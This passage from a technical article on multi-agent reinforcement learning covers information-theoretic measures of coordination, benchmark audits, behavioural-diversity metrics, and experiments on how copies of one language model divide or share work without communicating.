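The other 21 are harder to interpret. Memory cannot lower the best possible return, yet in one simulated-robot scenario the recurrent teams scored about 1,000 points less. The gap therefore depends on what training does with memory as well as on what the task requires. Hanabi, the card game of hints, had no reliable gap. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) took a similar result as a sign that their version of the game doesn't test memory. Their agents could see the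 entire discard pile, which leaves less to remember. In the 2026 paper they attribute the missing gap to training methods that fail to exploit memory. The test can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Measuring what actions depend on

The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if $Y$ is a fair coin toss and $X$ reveals the result. $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is the same quantity when $Z$ is already known.

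Tessera and colleagues use five such measures. In the table below, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, $h_i$ its local history and $h_i^-$ that history without the current observation. The last column gives the value, in bits, for two sighted robots at the second step of the split task. The robots toss a coin when together and stay where they are when apart.

| Measure | What it captures | Symbols | Robots |
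|---|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | How far an agent's observation predicts its action | $I(o_i;a_i)$ | 0 |
| History–action relevance | What its memory adds to that | $I(h_i^-;a_i\mid o_i)$ | 0.5 |
| Private information flow | What a teammate's history adds to the agent's own | $I(h_j;a_i\mid h_i)$ | 0 |
| Action–action coupling | How far simultaneous actions predict each other, given both observations | $I(a_i;a_j\mid o_i,o_j)$ | 0.5 |
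| Directed action information | What a teammate's past adds to the agent's own past, averaged over steps | $I(h_j^-;a_i\mid h_i^-)$ | 0.31 |

After the first step, the robots are together half the time. A robot that observes "apart" repeats its last site, so its memory determines its action, and the other robot's site can be inferred from its own. A robot that observes "together" tosses a coin, so its action is unpredictable. This gives the two values of 0.5. Directed action information is positive because robot 1's first move helps predict whether robot 2 will stay or toss.

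The first measure is zero even though the robots need their observations, because A and B are equally likely under both "together" and "apart". If training had fixed robot 1 at A and robot 2 at B, all five measures would be zero because nothing would vary. A team with low values may therefore still be coordinated, and its sensors may still be useful.

Action–action coupling can also be misleading. Each agent uses its own randomness to choose actions, so two agents' actions are independent given both full histories. Any coupling comes from something the agents remember, such as who went where, so the true coupling is zero for agents without memory.

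Private information flow has a more serious problem. Tessera and colleagues intend it to show whether one agent's private information matters for another's actions, but in the basic model its true value is always zero. An agent's action depends only on its own history and its own random draws, so once that history is known, a teammate's history does not help predict the action. Positive estimates arise because the method compares similar histories instead of identical ones, and a teammate's history can help tell similar histories apart. To test whether an agent lacks information its teammate has, one can give it the teammate's observations and see whether the return rises.

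### The audit of 37 scenarios

Estimates from samples are above zero even for independent quantities, so Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which destroys the dependence, and required the real value to exceed the average for shuffled data. They counted a property as present if any agent showed it under any of four training set-ups. This rule is lenient, so the last three columns probably overstate how common these properties are.

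| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving particles | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style battles, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One simulated robot, several agents controlling its joints | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
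| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, fully visible | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History–action relevance exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, which suggests that the agents' actions depended on their history, but memory raised the return in only 16.

Private information flow appeared in one in five Overcooked layouts, and in nine in eleven when the game's designers hid some information. The measure therefore responds to how much the agents' views differ, despite the problem with its definition. Private information flow appeared in two thirds of both the original and the randomised battles, which provides no evidence that the randomised maps made hidden information more important.

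The three particle tasks show how observations shape behaviour under one training method. In Simple Reference, each of two agents knows the other's goal and can send it in a message at every step. History–action relevance was lowest in this task, at about 6% of the uncertainty remaining in the agents' actions. In Speaker–Listener, only a stationary speaker knows the goal and can guide the listener through a narrow channel. Directed action information was highest in this task, above 15%.

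Simple Spread resembles the split task because its agents must cover different landmarks and cannot send messages. It had the highest history–action relevance and private information flow, and directed action information of about 12%. These results are consistent with agents using what they have seen of each other to avoid choosing the same landmark. The tasks also differ in their goals and in which agents can move, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the observations caused the differences.

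Every agent in the audit had its own network, so the 43% may not carry over to identical agents that share a policy.

### System Neural Diversity

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure how differently two agents would act if they received the same observation. They run the team, collect the set $B$ of all the agents' observations, and compute

$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o\in B}W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big),\qquad \text{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j).$$

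$W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussian policies with independent action dimensions, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it equals $\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|^2}$. For deterministic policies, it is the Euclidean distance between the two actions.

In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, four agents, two on each side of a rowboat, turn it by pushing with forces between −1 and 1. The best plan has one side push with +1 and the other with −1. Two of the six pairs of agents sit on the same side and are at distance 0, and the other four are at distance 2, so SND is $(4\times2)/6\approx1.33$. Teams held to this value during training learned fastest, while targets of 0.5 and 2 gave lower rewards.

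SND has two main properties. If all agents are at the same distance $x$ from each other, SND is $x$ for any team size. If $n$ agents form $c$ equal groups, with distance 0 inside a group and $x$ between groups, then

$$\text{SND}=x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)},$$

which falls as more agents duplicate the same behaviours. Bettini and colleagues checked this with agents that steer towards two goals, half the team to each. With two, four, six and eight agents, SND was 1.49, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.81. An older measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, rose from 1.49 to 1.91 over the same teams. Neither is wrong, but a tester who wants to know whether a team has spare agents for each role will find SND more useful.

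SND can also reveal a difference that does not appear in the return. Two physically different agents learned to fly in formation, first without wind, then with it, and then without it again. In the wind, agents with separate networks learned that one could shield the other. When the wind stopped, their reward went back to its earlier level, but SND stayed higher because they kept the shielding formation. When the wind returned, they earned the maximum reward immediately.

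The number of pairs grows with the square of the team size, so *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) averages over a chosen subset of pairs instead. With 100 agents, which form 4,950 pairs, the average over a random tenth of the pairs tracked full SND throughout training and took about a tenth of the computing time. A tester can also include only pairs that interact, such as neighbours. The result then measures local differences, and can be zero even if agents that never interact have very different policies.

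### Where System Neural Diversity is blind

If all agents share one policy that does not take an agent index as input, then $\pi_i(o)=\pi_j(o)$ for every observation, and SND is zero whatever the agents do. The table gives SND for one-step versions of the split task in which each robot sees where it starts. Since the robots choose between two sites, the distance is total variation.

| Team | SND | Runs that end at different sites |
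|---|---|---|
| One policy: each robot tosses a coin | 0 | Half |
| One policy: the robot on the left goes to A, the one on the right to B | 0 | All |
| Two policies: robot 1 always goes to A, robot 2 to B | 1 | All |
| Two policies: robot 1 always goes to A; robot 2 would go to B from the left but always starts on the right, where it chooses A | 0.5 | None |

SND is zero in the second row, where the robots always take different roles, and positive in the last row, where they always act alike. This is because the formula applies each policy to every agent's observations, including robot 1's starting point on the left, where robot 2 never starts.

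An agent index complicates the measurement because the stored observations include it, so comparing the shared policy with itself gives zero. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) addresses a similar case, in which a shared policy receives each robot's capabilities. It attaches each robot's capabilities in turn to the same observation and compares the outputs. The same method works for an index.

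In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) criticise SND for tying behaviour to particular agents, although agents may exchange roles in response to events. They give an example in which SND is zero while behaviours differ throughout the run. Their alternative, Neural Manifold Diversity, averages the distance between the behaviours in use, whichever agents carry them out. It still compares policies at the same observation, so the left–right rule in the table, a single policy, would also score zero.

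Finding out what the agents actually do requires watching them. In the split task, a tester can count the runs in which the agents end at different sites. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) includes a general measure, in which agents count as more alike the more their trajectories overlap. Such measures have the opposite weakness, because two robots that clean two rooms in the same way have no overlap and so count as different. It makes sense to report both kinds of measure.

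Differences in behaviour can also come from the agents' bodies or sensors. Hu and colleagues distinguish five types of heterogeneity, four from the environment and one from policy. They measure each with an average distance like the one in SND, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. To measure differences in observation, for example, they compare two agents' observation functions instead of their policies. They tested the distances on four agents in two groups. In one version the groups had different top speeds, and in another one group attracted nearby objects while the other repelled them. They could identify the kinds of difference they had built in from the distances. For agents that are supposed to be identical, a large distance of any type except policy might be a sign of a miswired sensor or a weak motor.

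### Adding noise and changing partners

The fifth test adds random errors to the observations of a trained team. Tessera and colleagues tested memoryless agents this way in two particle tasks, with errors of up to half of each reading's normal variation. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, as expected from its higher observation–action relevance, but two tasks are too few to show that this measure predicts sensitivity to noise in general. Noise also reveals roles that robots infer from unreliable readings, as the corridor experiments showed. A team that follows a timetable passes this test easily, so passing it doesn't show that the agents use their sensors well.

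The sixth test finds such teams. Suppose each training run of the split task fixes one robot at A and the other at B, with either assignment equally likely. Robot 1 from one run and robot 2 from another will then score one half on average when paired. Robots that toss a coin while they are together and stay put once they are apart work equally well with partners from any run that learned the same rule.

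Tessera and colleagues showed in their Prediction Game that the effect can be large. Each of four agents sees its two neighbours' last actions, chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. The team earns a reward for correct predictions. Blind agents received no observations.

| Partners | Recurrent | Memoryless | Recurrent, blind | Memoryless, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents they trained with | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
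| Two of them replaced by scripted agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because the team had settled on fixed action patterns that no agent needed to observe. All four teams lost about half their score when unfamiliar agents joined. Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle, memoryless ones did worse and blind ones failed, so the same networks can learn to use observations when a fixed convention isn't enough.

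Unfamiliar scripted partners are a harder test than partners from another training run, which may have learned something similar. Testers can check how different the partners are. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compares policies by the share of situations in which they choose different actions. If this share is near zero, a good score with the new partners means little. The same kind of test applies to teams of language models.

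### What this means for claims about partial observability

The blind and memoryless teams show that a method can score well on these benchmarks by learning a convention, and an improvement may come from learning that convention faster. High scores therefore don't establish that a method copes with partial observability, though researchers often present them as evidence that it does.

The benchmarks have several good defences. The audit describes what two standard training methods learned, and Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that stronger methods might give different results. The five Overcooked layouts without hidden information were not meant to require memory, and leaving them out raises the share that needs it from 43% to 50%. Memory helped in all 12 battle scenarios, and timetables failed when starts were random. A timetable can also be very hard to discover, so a benchmark that a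 timetable can solve may still be a fair test of exploration. Relying on a convention is reasonable too, since agreeing in advance is often the best thing a team can do and protects it against faulty sensors.

These answers defend the benchmarks as tests of learning, but they don't support the stronger claim about hidden information. A researcher can support that claim by training a blind team and a team with pooled observations on the same task, and reporting how much of the difference between them the method recovers:

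$$\frac{J_{\text{method}}-J_{\text{blind}}}{J_{\text{pooled}}-J_{\text{blind}}}.$$

In the three-step tiger problem, even a perfect method without communication recovers only about 59% of the gap in score between a blind team, which ignores its observations, and a pooled team, which shares all of them. If the two teams score almost the same on a task, the task has too little useful hidden information to test the claim.

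## Coordinating copies of one language model

Developers often run several copies of one language model as a team, for example to write software or plan the movements of a group of robots. The copies have the same weights, so they are identical agents with a shared policy. The parts of a Dec-POMDP have counterparts in such a team.

| Dec-POMDP | Team of copies |
|---|---|
| Shared policy | The model's weights and settings |
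| Local history | A copy's context: its instructions, earlier replies and tool results |
| Observation | The text that a step adds to that context |
| Private dice | Random sampling of the words in a reply |
| Agent index | A role name or number in the prompt |

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to turn Dec-POMDPs into text. Each copy receives a description of the game, its role and its history so far, and returns an action.

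Copies of a language model correspond only loosely to the identical agents of a Dec-POMDP because a model's choices depend on wording. Renaming the actions leaves the decision problem unchanged but can change what the model does. When Hayler's team renamed a light's "on" and "off" as two colours, or translated a game into German, several models chose differently.

Sampling is also a poor way to randomise a model's actions, because a model can word its reply in many ways and still choose the same action every time. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, made the wording of the answers more varied but did not change how often a model chose a costlier option.

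Finally, nobody has trained the copies on the task. The limits on what a shared policy can achieve still apply, but the copies may perform far below them.

### One-shot games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games without messages. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoffs, learned that its partner was the same model, and chose among two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

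Scores for each game run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the split task, both players toss fair coins in that equilibrium and succeed half the time, so a score of −0.5 would mean succeeding a quarter of the time.

The open-weight models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most did reasonably well when copies gained by matching. When copies gained by choosing different actions, several models scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B. Copies of these models tended to pick the same action, so they did worse than if they had chosen at random.

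The two hosted models did far better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when copies had to differ. In the split task, a score of 0.86 would mean succeeding 93% of the time, which copies with equal histories cannot do.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of a player index that could break the tie. However, they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and GPT-5.6 Luna must have used this or a similar difference between the copies to score so high. The weaker models probably had an index too but failed to use it.

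The suite also included games between two teams of two or three copies. Only the open-weight models played these, because each trial takes four to ten model calls, which would have been too expensive with the hosted models. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the models scored below zero in nearly every kind of game. The results don't show whether stronger models would also struggle in larger groups.

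### Targets to divide and targets to share

Yuan and colleagues, whose bounds on shared distributions apply here, test language models in an environment they call DivvyBench. Two copies of a model have ten steps to take eight targets, such as balls on a table. At each step, both choose a target simultaneously, without exchanging messages. In one setting, a copy takes a target only if the other chooses a different one. In another, the copies take a target only if both choose it. A mixed setting contains both kinds of target.

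All the copies were of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and their prompts differed only in a label, Leader or Follower. The table shows the percentage of 150 episodes in which the copies took every target.

| Prompt | Targets to divide | Targets to share | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: reason, then act | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predict the partner's choice and respond to it | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
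| Read the scene (the method of Yuan's team) | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |

Plain copies share targets almost perfectly and divide them badly, which is the pattern of the meet and split tasks.

Predicting the partner's choice helps copies divide targets, even though the predictions are usually wrong in this task. They were right only about 30% of the time when the copies had to choose different targets, compared with more than 90% when they had to choose the same one. Seeing the partner's past choices did not improve the predictions. A copy that expects its partner to take the first target may switch to the second, but the partner can reason the same way and switch too.

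The scene-reading prompt has each copy work out whether the roles already divide the work and whether each target needs one agent, all of them or several in turn. The copy then divides the work among the whole team and takes its role's part. Both copies read the same scene, so they usually arrive at the same division.

Yuan's team tested how much the label matters by keeping the scene-reading prompt and changing only how the copies told themselves apart. These are the success rates when the copies had to divide the targets.

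| Label | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Leader and Follower | 100 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

When the copies had to share the targets, they succeeded every time, whatever their labels and the temperature. Labels helped them divide the targets without making sharing harder. But a label helps only if the copies have a rule for turning it into a choice. With the plain prompt at temperature 0, copies labelled Leader and Follower never finished dividing the balls.

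Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that randomness cannot replace a label holds for the randomness that sampling gave their model, since unlabelled copies succeeded at most 13% of the time. But the earlier calculation showed that unlabelled copies with real dice and memory could finish within the ten steps almost every time.

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the prompt covering the same distinction that DivvyBench builds into its targets. The prompt also gave the best average results in two other environments, a shared resource pool and the cooking game Overcooked, though by smaller margins in Overcooked. On DivvyBench, it remained effective with three other open-weight models and with teams of up to five. Yuan's team did not test the strongest hosted models.

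### Copies that see different things

In the same paper, Yuan's team tested observability directly. They showed both copies the same targets but reversed the order of the list for one of them, and told both that the orders might differ.

| Prompt, with one list reversed | Targets to divide | Targets to share | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.7 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Predict the partner | 85.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
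| Read the scene | 99.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |

For plain copies, reversing one list raised success at dividing from 41% to 95% and cut success at sharing from 97% to zero. Each copy tends to take the target at the top of its own list, so two copies usually pick the same target unless one list is reversed. The two robots that numbered their sites independently had a similar problem, but here the lists differ in a fixed way and the effect is much larger.

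Copies that read the scene cope better because they can build an order that doesn't depend on the list. They followed the list's order in 94% of their decisions when their lists matched, and sorted the targets by name in 62% when one list was reversed. Each copy can do this sorting alone, and they all reach the same order if they see the same names.

In another test, the scene-reading copies couldn't see their partner's past actions. Their success rate hardly changed, at 98.7% when dividing targets and 100% when sharing them or facing both kinds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method works where agents can't observe one another.

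The test does not fully hide the partner's actions, because each copy still sees which targets remain and whether the last step took anything. If a copy took the red ball and the blue one has gone too, its partner must have taken the blue one. If both chose the same target and collided, each can tell from the failure. A stricter test would also hide the remaining targets. The result still fits the earlier finding that agents with an index can agree on a division without seeing each other.

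### Asking who should take the target

Copies that are good at agreeing can divide work if the designer asks all of them who should take a given target, rather than asking each copy which target it will take. Every copy should then give the same answer.

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with two to six simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. The robots saw the whole map and exchanged one ranking of the goals. When several robots wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of the model to name a winner. The copies received the same description of the conflict, including the distances and payoffs, and differed only in which robot they answered for.

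In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, the last robot arrives after 8 steps, and if robot 2 takes G, it arrives after 5. The payoffs make "robot 2" the best answer for both copies.

Seven open-weight models were tested at temperature 0 on 8,511 conflicts. All the copies named the same winner on the first attempt in 99.0% of conflicts for Gemma 4 12B and 96.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, but in only 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than when the lowest-numbered robot always won. They took 13.7 and 13.8 steps with the two Gemma 4 models, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

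The lowest-number rule already produces perfect agreement, so the models helped by choosing better winners. But every robot had the full table of distances, so each could have run the same short program to compute the best assignment without conflicts. The method is more useful when the relevant factors are hard to put into a formula, a case this experiment did not test.

### Conventions that copies invent separately

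Copies that need to agree on the meaning of a signal face a harder problem, because the game may not favour one meaning over another. Hayler and colleagues study this with the game Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall for a reward of -5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

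If both players know whether "light on" means cat or dog, they earn 10. If each picks a meaning at random and Bob guesses, they average 0. Removing the wall earns $10-5=5$ whatever they believe about the light, so it is the best choice for players who have not agreed on a meaning.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Each model's written reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini 3 Pro was consistent, so it coordinated well with copies of itself and badly with other models.

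Separate runs of one model can also reach opposite conventions. In another experiment, models wrote a program for both roles. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.2 when they played both roles and −7.5 when paired with a program from another run of the same model. The comparison rests on only three pairings, but it shows the gap between self-play and cross-play that other-play was designed to close.

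Models did worse when told that their partner was a copy, even though one might expect a copy to find the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials with the normal prompt, but in only about 5% when the prompt described its partner as an identical instance. With the second prompt, it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also removed the wall less often. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps only if the model uses the same, informative convention each time.

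Newer models do not reliably avoid this problem. The next table shows how often each model, acting as Alice, removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort. The prompt did not mention copies.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model than GPT-5.2, chose the safe option much less often.

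As a remedy, Hayler's team added a short instruction, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*, to every agent's prompt. It tells the agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or on a role assignment that could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, every pairing of four recent models that they tested in Cat and Dog removed the wall and earned 5.

The same instruction does harm when the team needs an arbitrary convention. In a ten-round version of the game, the players can build a convention as they go. GPT-5.2 earned an average of 82.7 without the instruction and 50 with it, because the instructed copies took the safe option in every round. Yuan's team also tested the instruction on DivvyBench, where copies using it succeeded only 57% of the time at dividing targets and 67% at sharing them. The instruction rules out the simplest way to divide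 the work, a role assignment such as "The Leader takes the first ball", because the roles could be reversed.

### Copies that watch their neighbours

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed copies of one language model on a ring of 3, 5 or 11 nodes. Each copy had to choose one of two colours and avoid matching its neighbours. With two colours and an odd number of nodes, at least one pair of neighbours always clashes. Each copy saw its neighbours' current and past colours and could keep private notes. If all the copies start with the same colour and each switches to avoid its neighbours, they all clash again, and this can repeat forever.

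OpenAI's reasoning model o3 usually escaped the loop. It scored 73, 58 and 70 on the three rings, on a scale where 0 means staying at the starting number of clashes and 100 means the minimum throughout. GPT-4.1 nano scored below 5 on all three. According to o3's notes, its copies had begun to wait a turn before switching, to see whether a neighbour would resolve the clash. Waiting works only if the copies don't all wait at once, so they still had to differ in some way. A simple program in which each node updated its colour with probability 0.3 scored higher than o3 on every ring.

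The gap between o3 and the other models is out of date. In small tests on the three-node ring, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the minimum. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that the node with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. The prompt had always included node numbers, so the weaker models could have used the same rule.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide separately in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with fixed capacity. All the agents saw the number of requests in recent rounds, rather than a view of their neighbours. Each agent had its own reward, so this is not a Dec-POMDP. The teams also mixed several models with personality prompts such as "optimist", so the agents were not pure copies.

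With four agents and two units, requests exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a fair coin, the expected figure would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute the higher rates to synchronisation, in which agents that reason alike about the same history make the same choice at the same time.

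The evidence for this explanation is weak. In runs where three agents had the same personality prompt, the measure of independence was between 2.88 and 2.98, where 3 means that the agents' choices are uncorrelated. A shared bias towards requesting is enough to explain the overload. Three agents that independently request a single unit 80% of the time exceed capacity in 90% of rounds, and the three agents with the optimist prompt did so in 89%. The runs also differed in several ways at once, so they don't establish that larger models are worse, and the models are several generations old. The designer's problem is the same under either explanation, because copies with the same history and bias won't spread their requests unless something makes them differ.

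### The newest models and a die

Wang tested four recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, as teams of copies without memory, messages or labels. Each copy saw only its own state and its neighbours'. When a prompt gave the copies a rule that required random choices with known probabilities, all four models always chose the more likely option. Two of them did so even though they had calculated the correct probabilities in their reasoning. In one reply, the model wrote that it had no random number generator.

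Wang then offered the copies a die, a tool that picks among the options with weights set by the model. The 81 copies formed a triangular grid, and each took one of three roles, trying to avoid the roles of its six neighbours. A copy can get stuck with one clash when every other role would give it more. In 96 single trials of that situation, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its role after a weighted roll 21 times, and the other three models almost never did. On the full grid, Claude Opus 5.5 reached zero clashes after 22 rounds in one run and 34 in another. The other models still had 17, 17 and 22 clashes after 40 rounds.

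Neighbours on this grid never updated at the same time, so the die helped them escape dead ends but did not have to break ties. In another test, twelve copies moved at the same time around a three-lane circular track, six in each direction. Two copies that meet head-on can pass if, for example, one changes lane and the other goes straight.

Most pairs that met saw slightly different surroundings, such as a third copy visible to only one of them, so their answers could differ even without a die. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 passed each other within the round in about half of these encounters, and copies of GPT-6.2 Astra in about a fifth. A blocked copy of GPT-6.2 Astra facing the same situation again repeated its answer about 19 times in 20. With a die, its copies passed each other as often as those of Claude Opus 5.5, and the average number of blocked copies fell from about three to under 1.5.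 Claude Opus 5.5 already varied its answers, and its copies only took longer to settle into one-way lanes with the die. Wang made only eight such runs, so the differences between models are less certain than the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely varied its answers.

These results show that some of the earlier findings are out of date. Small open-weight models fail at games where copies must differ, but hosted models can succeed when the copies have player numbers. Current models can also escape loops that trapped most models in early 2025. But without a die, a recent model may still give the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. The published runs of DivvyBench and Cat and Dog described here did not include the strongest models in Wang's study, so those figures come from somewhat older or smaller models.

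### What to show each copy

The designer of a team of copies decides what each one sees, and the right choice depends on whether the copies have to differ or agree.

| In the prompt | When copies must divide work | When copies must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The list of options | The same list in the same order | The same list in the same order |
| A label | A different number for each copy, with a rule that turns it into a task | Unnecessary, but usually harmless |
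| Random numbers | A separate draw for each copy, made by a tool | One draw that every copy sees |
| Teammates' plans | Assignments or claims, before work starts | One proposal for all to follow |
| The question | "Who should take this?" | "Which option should everyone take?" |

Giving the copies differently ordered lists would also make them divide work, but it would stop many of them from agreeing later. The order can differ by accident, for example if a search tool returns the same files in a different order to each copy. Sorting every list before adding it to the prompt prevents this.

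*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a random number doesn't separate the copies if they all see the same value. It becomes useful when combined with an index, like the coin that both robots could see. If the number is 2, copy 1 can start at the second task, copy 2 at the third, and so on. Copies that share a limited resource can use their indices to take turns. With four copies and two units, copies 1 and 2 can request in odd rounds and copies 3 and 4 in even ones, so requests never exceed capacity.

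Copies of a model can duplicate each other's work even when they share a record of what they have finished. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that improved the same software library and could read each other's notes and completed attempts. Within 13 minutes they had written two features twice, and the duplicates did not improve the best score. The first duplication happened before either agent could see the other's attempt. In the second case, one agent had posted a claim, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. The paper's remedy is an adviser that assigns the work explicitly. Where claims are the only option, the software that runs the agents can check for an existing claim each time an agent starts a task, instead of relying on the agent to look.

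When a job contains both kinds of work, the prompt should state how many copies each part needs. For example, two copies reviewing a program might have to check different files but use the same severity scale. The designer can number the copies, assign odd-numbered files to one and even-numbered files to the other, and include the scale in both prompts.

The designer can then test the team in cross-play, as with trained agents, and run separate tests with the temperature set to 0 and with one copy's list shuffled. A drop in performance at temperature 0 suggests that the copies rely on sampling to act differently, and a drop after shuffling suggests that they rely on list order.
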